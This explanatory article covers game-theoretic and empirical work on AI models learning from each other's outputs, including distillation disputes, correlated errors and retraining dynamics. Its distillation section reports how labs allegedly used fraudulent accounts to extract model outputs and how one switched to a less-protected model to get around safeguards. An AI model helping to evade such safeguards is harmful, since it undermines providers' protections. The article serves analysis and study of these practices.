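# Game-theoretic models of AI systems that learn from each other's outputs

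## Games, players and the ways one AI system learns from another

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, with economics in mind, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that learn from one another. Such learning is hard to avoid. Language models write some of the web text used to train later models, companies train their models on answers collected from a competitor's, and software agents that set prices or bargain adjust to what other agents do. The developers of these systems are often rival companies or countries. Researchers use game-theoretic models to study where a group of systems ends up when each keeps learning from the rest, and whether their developers intended that outcome.

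### How developers train and update a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The answer a user reads is therefore a sample, and the same question can produce a different answer next time. The system's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an output or action in each situation. Anyone who collects enough answers can estimate much of that rule without seeing inside the model.

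The inside of a model consists of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights in stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, an algorithm runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. After release, developers usually update a model by more fine-tuning because repeating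 pre-training is so expensive.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed the published documentation of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and concluded that developers train new generations on part of their earlier data plus newly collected web content. The initial datasets also overlap between companies, since early GPT, Llama and PaLM models all drew on Wikipedia and collections of books. Two rival models can therefore resemble each other before either has learned anything from the other, so similarity is weak evidence of copying.

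### Three routes from one system to another

The least deliberate way for one AI system to learn from another is through the web. Someone posts text that company A's model wrote, company B's software collects it along with millions of other pages, and B's next model trains on it, even if nobody at B decided to learn from A. Vu and colleagues study this as data-mediated interaction, the influence of one model on another through outputs that enter the other's training data. In their formal version, several developers start with shared public data and their own private data, and at each update they add text drawn evenly from all the developers' current models. The developers never share their private data, but a model's published outputs can pass on some of what it learned from that data to competitors. Such text is synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model rather than by people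 or measurement. The developer who collects it may not know that it is synthetic.

In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so it works on closed models. It also requires a teacher that already exists, so it cannot directly push the most advanced capabilities further. Companies often distill from their own models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned other models on reasoning text from its R1 model. Strategic questions arise when the teacher belongs to another developer, as in the distillation campaigns that several providers have accused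 competitors of running.

Systems can also learn from each other during use, without passing training text between them. For example, two pricing agents in the same market may each observe the other's prices and adjust their own. This adjustment may change an agent's weights, if reinforcement learning continues after every round, or leave them unchanged, if the agent keeps a record of past moves in memory and bases its next move on that record. One of the oldest rules of this kind is fictitious play, from 1951, in which an agent counts how often its opponent has made each move and then makes the move that does best against those frequencies. The rule assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed, which is not the case when the opponent is also learning. An agent that adapts to a rival may do the opposite of what the rival does if that yields a higher payoff, whereas a student that trains on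 a teacher's answers tends to become more like the teacher.

### What makes a situation a game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains what a game is by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. With the rock, the kicker need only consider its weight, the slope and whether the kick will hurt their foot. The person will see the kick coming, dodge or kick back, and form expectations about the kicker's next move. A game is a situation like the second, in which at least one party can do well only by anticipating how others will respond.

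The players in a game are those who make choices. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action for every circumstance the player might face, and a machine's strategy is its policy. A player needs no mind to have payoffs and a strategy. Since the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility in 1938, many theorists have treated a player as anything whose behaviour consistently looks like the pursuit of some goal, which includes a bee, a firm or a country. A trained model can qualify too, although some assumptions that game theorists make about human players fail for software.

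A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. No player can then gain by changing its choice alone, though the players may still prefer a different outcome.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played often

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard illustration, the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

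| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let the players be two sellers, who cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting. If the other seller cooperates, undercutting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other undercuts, joining in brings 1 instead of 0. Random policies change nothing. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability *q*, cooperation yields 3*q* on average and defection 1 + 4*q*, so defection is ahead by 1 + *q* whatever *q* may be. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Each player gets 1 where both could have had 3, and neither has made a mistake. ("Cooperate" is only a label, of course. The sellers' customers would much rather see them both defect, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, name pricing algorithms as a case where cooperation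 between machines is the thing to prevent.)

Repeating the game can change the result, depending on how the game ends. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Since round 99 then cannot influence round 100, both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Now suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability *δ*. (A player who values each later round at a fraction *δ* of the one before faces the same arithmetic.) There is no known last round from which to reason backwards. Consider the policy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Against it, steady cooperation is worth

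3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*),

while a defection now is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more. From that point on, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

A milder policy sustains cooperation only at a higher *δ*. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player facing it can defect once, take the punishment in the next round and return to cooperation, which gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later. This is unprofitable only if *δ* is at least 2/3. The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, whereas only their order mattered in the single game. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the lone defector 4 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold for grim trigger to *δ* = 1/3.

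Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, however long the game. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that a repeated game has a huge range of equilibria when the players care enough about future payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation may occur in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite the problem of which equilibrium the players will reach as one reason not to rely too heavily on repetition. Another of their reasons is that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once.

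### Moving first

So far the players have moved simultaneously, which in game theory means that each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If one firm settles its marketing plan months before its competitor but keeps the plan secret, the two have still moved simultaneously. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds to that commitment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to a single move achieves nothing. The follower does better by defecting after either move, and the leader can foresee this, so it defects too. Committing to a rule can produce cooperation. If the leader binds itself to match the follower's move, the follower gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The follower has to see the commitment and the leader has to be unable to escape it, because the leader would gain 2 by defecting once the follower had cooperated. A company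 that sells access to its model, with published prices and defences against copying already in place, is roughly in the leader's position toward a competitor that is still deciding whether to distil it.

### Developers as players, models as players

AI developers and the models they sell make choices at different levels. Developers choose training data, how to release a model and how to defend it, while deployed models choose answers, prices or moves in a negotiation. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on both levels. Some studies put language models into auctions and bargaining games as players, while others treat the models as commercial products of the companies that own them.

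The two levels can be different games even when the same payoffs underlie both. Suppose two developers each deploy an agent, and the agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with *δ* = 0.9. Each developer chooses between an agent that plays grim trigger and one that always defects. The table gives the average payoff per round, with each round weighted *δ* times as much as the one before.

| | Rival deploys grim trigger | Rival deploys constant defection |
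|---|---|---|
| **Deploy grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Deploy constant defection** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Although the agents face a prisoner's dilemma in every round, the developers' choice of which agent to deploy is not one. A developer who expects the rival to deploy grim trigger should do the same, and a developer who expects constant defection should match that. Both pairings are equilibria, and both developers prefer the one with grim trigger, so their problem is more about trusting each other than resisting the temptation to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld similarly treat two people, Alice and Bob, as the players and let each submit a program that makes the move, so ordinary game theory applies to Alice and Bob however one views their programs.

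Agents' goals can also differ from their developers', and even a small difference may be enough to cause a bad outcome. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower of the two is the service's overall quality, which is what people care about. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, split equally if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both choose 6, either can gain by dropping to 5, and the same holds at every step down. The only equilibrium is quality 0, where each agent gets 2 and the public gets nothing.

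### Retraining without a game

AI systems can influence one another for years without interacting strategically. In the workflow of Vu and colleagues, every developer follows a fixed procedure of gathering new public text, mixing it with older data in set proportions, and retraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes strategic interaction as a situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices. In this workflow, each outcome depends on the other models' outputs, but no developer chooses anything in response, so each treats the web as part of the environment rather than as the work of other players.

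Such a process may have a fixed point, a state of several models that another round of retraining leaves unchanged. A fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In an invented market that illustrates the difference, two firms each use a model to decide how much to sell. The price is 42 minus a quarter of the total quantity, and producing *x* units costs *x*²/2. At each retraining, the model treats the latest price as fixed and finds the most profitable quantity, which with these costs equals the price. If both firms start at 21 units, the price is 31.5, so both move to 31.5 units, then to 26.25, and continue in shrinking swings until they settle at the fixed point of 28 units each, where each firm earns 392.

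Yet a firm that noticed its own effect on the price could cut back to 24 units and earn 408. If both firms reason this way, they arrive at the Nash equilibrium of 24 units each and each earn 432. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) and *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) call the point where such retraining settles a performatively stable equilibrium. At this equilibrium, each player does the best it can against the data that everyone's current decisions produce, but ignores that a different decision would have produced different data.

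Retraining becomes a game when at least one participant considers how others will respond before choosing what to do. For example, a developer might hide its model's step-by-step reasoning because competitors would train on it. A developer that filters scraped text by a fixed rule is not making this kind of choice.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about these interactions comes from several sources, none of which covers the whole subject. Companies report copying, and researchers measure how similar released models are. These observations concern real systems, but shared training data makes causes hard to separate. Mathematical models give exact answers for simplified learners. Vu and colleagues, for example, prove their theorems for linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. Training experiments can establish cause because researchers control the student model's training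 data, but the models are usually smaller than commercial ones. Laboratory games record what models do when the payoffs are known, though the payoffs are often just numbers in a prompt. Market data on pricing software involve real money, but researchers can rarely inspect the algorithms that set the prices.

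## What is observed: training on rivals' outputs and likeness between rival models

Most of the public record of distillation between rivals comes from the companies whose models were the teachers. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American laboratories' work, TechInformed reported. Google and Anthropic also complained about Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Researchers have separately studied whether rival models resemble each other, by comparing the mistakes released models make and how they carry out tasks.

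### Anthropic's counts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with its Claude models. The requests concentrated on some of Claude's most valuable skills, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from the teacher's judgements rather than by imitating its answers.

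In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a fourth company, Alibaba, and attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to its Qwen laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its list had grown to seven laboratories.

| Company (its models) | Exchanges, February | Exchanges, September | Period of the September count |
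|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
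| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

These figures are a poor guide to growth or relative size. DeepSeek's September count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000, although Moonshot's total is larger. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's count rose eightyfold between February and September, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the rise came from new copying and how much from better detection.

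Not every exchange is a training example, either. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the responses as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the count includes all of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

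The same disclosures describe developers responding to each other's moves, which makes distillation a game. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker protection. Anthropic has responded by changing what its models reveal of their reasoning. All of this is Anthropic's account, but the interactions it describes have the structure of a Stackelberg game with the provider as leader.

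### The government advisory

The US government made its own accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA (its signals intelligence agency), CISA (its cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. StepFun is not on Anthropic's list.

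The agencies claimed more than Anthropic's counts could support. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a lot of material it does not need, and the advisory does not estimate how good the models would have been without distillation.

Some details in the advisory also look careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1's release early that year. DeepSeek updated V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant that version, but their dates are still wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, though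 OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't disprove the central charge, but they make the advisory weak support for particular claims about which model learned from which.

### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American government's accusations on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as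 unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

The ministry's comparison with American companies leaves out permission, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate method, but they complain of deception and breach of contract. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and invite others to build on them, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

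Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leaders. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

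People with less at stake also had doubts. In July the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation after the release of its Kimi K3 model. AI researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Even OpenAI was cautious at first. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence tying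 Moonshot to the activity.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that the laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models, and that observers are wrong to take this progress as a sign that the limits have failed. Its case for the limits is therefore stronger if distillation explains more of the progress. Fortune (2026) also reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion that the company paid in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training. The settlement may make Anthropic a less sympathetic complainant, but it doesn't affect whether its counts are right.

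### From exchanges to learning

A provider can see the requests it receives and the answers it sends, but it usually can't see how the answers are used later. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models. In some cases Anthropic could see more than usual, because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. If Anthropic has read them correctly, records like these are much better evidence of distillation than a large number of requests, but they still don't show how much the student model improved.

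Measuring how much a student model gained from a teacher's answers would require training the student twice, with and without them. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute because it can understate or overstate the effect. Fine-tuning can work with as few as 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February could have mattered a lot. Alibaba's 151 million could include a lot of repetition, with the last 100 million adding almost nothing. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected. This makes a large effect plausible but doesn't show how large it was for any particular model.

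Test scores also do not show whether Chinese models improved by distilling American ones. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. SCSP is an American organisation that wants to protect the American lead, yet it cautions that the providers' counts lack independent verification and that convergence in scores does not establish its cause. By its approximate readings, the gap shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. It was therefore widening during much of the period in which the agencies say the campaigns were under way. This does not rule out distillation by the Chinese companies, since the gap also depends on how fast American models improve and might have widened further without distillation.

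Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models, and it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition. A Chinese model with a similar score may also have reached it without such distillation. Two models that each answer 97% of the questions correctly must give the same answer to at least 94% of them, however they were trained.

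### Agreement on wrong answers

Shared mistakes are better evidence of likeness between models than shared correct answers, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore compared pairs of models only on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

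When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Almost every pair exceeded the random rate. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

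They then used regression to find which features of a pair go with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Higher accuracy also went with more agreement. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimates add up to about 5 points on that leaderboard and more than 13 on Helm, where sharing a developer added only 2. The most capable models from competing companies thus tend to make the same mistakes.

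Random choice is too low a standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that the wrong options on a question attract 75%, 15% and 10% of all mistaken answers. Two models that err independently will then agree with probability

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595,

which is almost exactly the Helm average. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will seem to share an error, and such cases make up a larger part of the apparent errors of very accurate models. Convergence on correct answers can therefore creep back into a measure designed to exclude it.

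Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted more carefully for tempting wrong answers. They tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they estimated how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on each question, then measured how far the pair's agreement exceeded that level. A wrong answer shared by the pair therefore adds little to this measure if almost every other model also chose it.

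Their main question was whether the way two models write predicts whether they fail together. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks and compared the responses with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

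Two responses that each compress to 1,000 bytes, and together to 1,600, are at distance 0.6. The distance between a response and its copy is close to 0, because repeating text the compressor has already stored takes very little space. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that response length and the mix of characters could explain, leaving a measure of how differently the models order and structure their text.

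Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The correlation averaged −0.216 across the ten benchmarks, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses. It was negative on all ten, but statistically distinguishable from zero on only four. The effect is modest, and it shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger measures of similarity in meaning. Still, models that write alike in ordinary prose also tend to make the same errors in mathematics and science, a pattern that a few badly designed questions could hardly produce. The method reveals less about errors common to all 38 models, because these raise the baseline that it subtracts.

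These shared errors cause practical problems. Developers use models to grade other models, and Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A developer that uses a rival's model as a grader in training, as Anthropic says DeepSeek and Zhipu did, could therefore miss errors the two models share. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ or about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is harmless, since even perfect and independent judges would tend to reject the same unsuitable people.

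### Forecasting errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found higher correlations in forecasting. Spiro asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, but much of this may be arithmetic, because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's probability. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, but the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

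Spiro concluded that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise. But every model's error on a question subtracts the same outcome, and this alone produces a correlation. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and flip separate coins to choose between 20% and 80%, on questions where half the answers are "yes". The variance of their forecasts is 0.09 and the variance of the outcomes is 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is

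0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74.

Two forecasters who have nothing in common thus match the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. This applies to good forecasters too, because an event that surprises everyone gives everyone a large error in the same direction. Spiro's range also comes from earlier research, not from people answering these questions. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts with each other separately for questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no".

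All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They need not have learned this from one another, since a forecaster who drifts toward 50% when unsure will also overestimate "yes" if most of the events do not happen.

### Which causes the studies can separate

Whatever likeness remains could come from common web data, similar fine-tuning, distillation, or convergence on correct answers. The studies can largely separate convergence on correct answers from the other explanations by looking only at errors and adjusting for tempting wrong answers, but they cannot separate the other three from each other. Tieman and Markou suspect that training data, architectures, development methods and perhaps distillation have all made models more alike, but they did not test this intuition.

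Shared web data is the cause most likely to apply to all the models, because the early training sets of rival companies overlapped so much. Spiro found weak evidence for it in human forecasts. Across five topics, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of forecasts the Metaculus community made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those forecasters could not have learned from ChatGPT, so Spiro infers that the models absorbed human biases from their training text. But the correlation rests on only five data points, and the average errors for people and models again come from subtracting the same outcomes.

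None of these studies compared rival models before and after fine-tuning, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of similar fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of having the same developer, but that could reflect shared data, shared fine-tuning methods or distillation, since companies often distil their own models. The link between accuracy and likeness is just as ambiguous. If weaker developers distil from stronger ones, their models should become both more accurate and more like the leaders' models, but more training on the same public data could produce the same pattern.

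A single measurement of likeness also cannot show homogenisation, the shrinking of differences between models' outputs that mathematical models of repeated retraining predict. To observe it, researchers would have to ask successive models from the same developers a fixed set of questions. More accurate models have more similar errors, and newer models are usually more accurate, which suggests such a trend, but the finding about errors comes from comparing models rather than following them over time.

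Distillation is easiest to study where the teacher is public knowledge. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared coding agents by the sequence of actions they took while repairing software, such as searching the code, reading a file, editing it or running a test. One of the ten agents was SWE-agent-LM-32B, which its developers had made by fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-32B on the recorded work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale measured the difference between two agents with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two agents that choose actions with probabilities *p* and *q*, this is

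H((*p* + *q*)/2) − H(*p*)/2 − H(*q*)/2,

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable a choice is. The divergence is 0 if the agents choose every action equally often and 1 if they have no action in common.

The student and teacher differed by 0.25. The average difference between successive generations within one model family was 0.52, and the difference between the same model running in two different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results) was 0.53. The student also shared the teacher's unusual habit of running a test immediately after creating a file. The teacher did this about 10 times as often as usual, and the student about 6 times as often.

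This fits the idea that distillation passes on a way of working as well as correct solutions, which would be a mild case of trait transfer. But the evidence is a single pair of agents, which worked on different numbers of tasks. They also ran in the same scaffold, which strongly influences behaviour by Oderinwale's own measurements. The scaffold is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the Claude and GPT models in the study used it too, and generations within those families still differed more than this pair did. The comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B running in that scaffold without training on Claude's work. If that model already behaved much like Claude, distillation would explain little of the resemblance.

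## Models of systems retrained on each other's outputs

Comparisons of released models show how similar rival systems are today, but not how further rounds of training on each other's outputs would change them. To study that question, researchers specify a retraining rule and trace its effects over many rounds, either mathematically or by training small models. The best-known early result concerned a single model.

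### One model and its own outputs

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output, the models get progressively worse, and rare material disappears first. Researchers call this model collapse.

Sampling explains why rare material disappears. Suppose one in 1,000 documents that a model writes is about an obscure craft, and a developer trains a new model on 1,000 of these documents. The chance that none of them is about the craft is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model will have no examples to learn from, and neither will its successors.

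Errors about common material pile up too. Imagine a model that consists of a single number, its estimate of an average, and let *v* be the variance of the error that one batch of samples introduces. If each generation uses only the newest batch, every round adds a fresh error to the old ones, and after *t* rounds the variance is *tv*. If the developer keeps all the earlier batches, starting with the real one, then batch *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the data and adds only *v*/*t*² to the variance. The total never exceeds

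*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *v*π²/6 ≈ 1.64*v*.

So a developer who keeps the real data ends up with a model that is only somewhat worse. Vu and colleagues report that later work extended the π²/6 limit to models in general. They also think it is unrealistic to discard all the old data, as the original collapse experiments did. But keeping everything makes the dataset grow with every round, so their model assumes a fixed training budget.

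### Several developers drawing on one web

In this model, *K* developers retrain at the same time, and two weights set the mix of training data. The weight *α* is the share of new synthetic text in each update, and *β* divides the remaining real data between private and public sources. The paper's prose describes *β* as the public share, but its formulas apply it to the private data. This makes no difference when *β* is 0.5. With two developers and both weights at 0.5, each developer's update contains equal parts private data, public data, outputs from its own model and outputs from its rival's model.

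The theory covers linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Take the simplest case of one coefficient, which everyone's data cover equally well. Let *a* be the value that a developer's real data suggest, and *m* the average of all the developers' current estimates. Retraining then gives that developer

new estimate = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αm* + noise,

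where the noise arises because the synthetic data are a finite sample. Averaging this over the developers shows that *m* approaches the average of their *a* values, and the remaining gap shrinks by the factor *α* each round. The noise in *m* levels off as well. If each round of sampling has variance *s*, the variance of *m* settles at *sα*²/(1 − *α*²), which is *s*/3 when *α* is 0.5. At *α* = 1 no real data remain and the variance grows by *s* every round, just as in the collapse of a single model.

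With many features, a matrix Q replaces *α*, and the estimates converge if the spectral radius of Q is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which each multiplication by the matrix stretches or shrinks a disturbance. Vu and colleagues proved that the spectral radius of Q is below 1 for every *α* below 1 if the synthetic data cover the features in the same proportions as the private data.

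In the version with many features, developers can also learn from each other about features missing from their own data, an effect that cannot appear with a single model. Suppose the true coefficient of some feature is 8. Developer B learns this from its real data and starts at 8, but A's data lack the feature, so A starts at 0 and can learn about it only from synthetic data. B gives real and synthetic data equal weight. After the first exchange A is at 4, and B has dropped to 6 because half of the synthetic data came from A. The next two rounds bring them to 5 and 6.5, then to 5.75 and 6.88, and eventually both reach 8. B's losses are temporary because it keeps training on its real data. If B had discarded those data, both would have stayed at about 4.

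To find how much synthetic data is best, Vu and colleagues calculated the long-run error for four developers whose data had gaps of this kind, and compared it with the error of someone who held everyone's real data. The developers did best overall with *α* and *β* both at 0.5.

### Experiments with small language models

They then tried the procedure on language models, using OPT with 350 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion. They fine-tuned existing models because training from scratch was too expensive. One model had science questions as its private data, the other had school mathematics problems, and the public data was a collection of books. In each generation, every model trained for 100 steps on 12,500 examples.

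The table gives results for the two 1-billion-parameter Llama models after 15 generations, with *β* at 0.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better, though losses on different tasks are not comparable. Similarity compares numerical summaries of the two models' outputs and has a maximum of 1.

| | Start | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
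| Loss: maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Loss: science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Loss: maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
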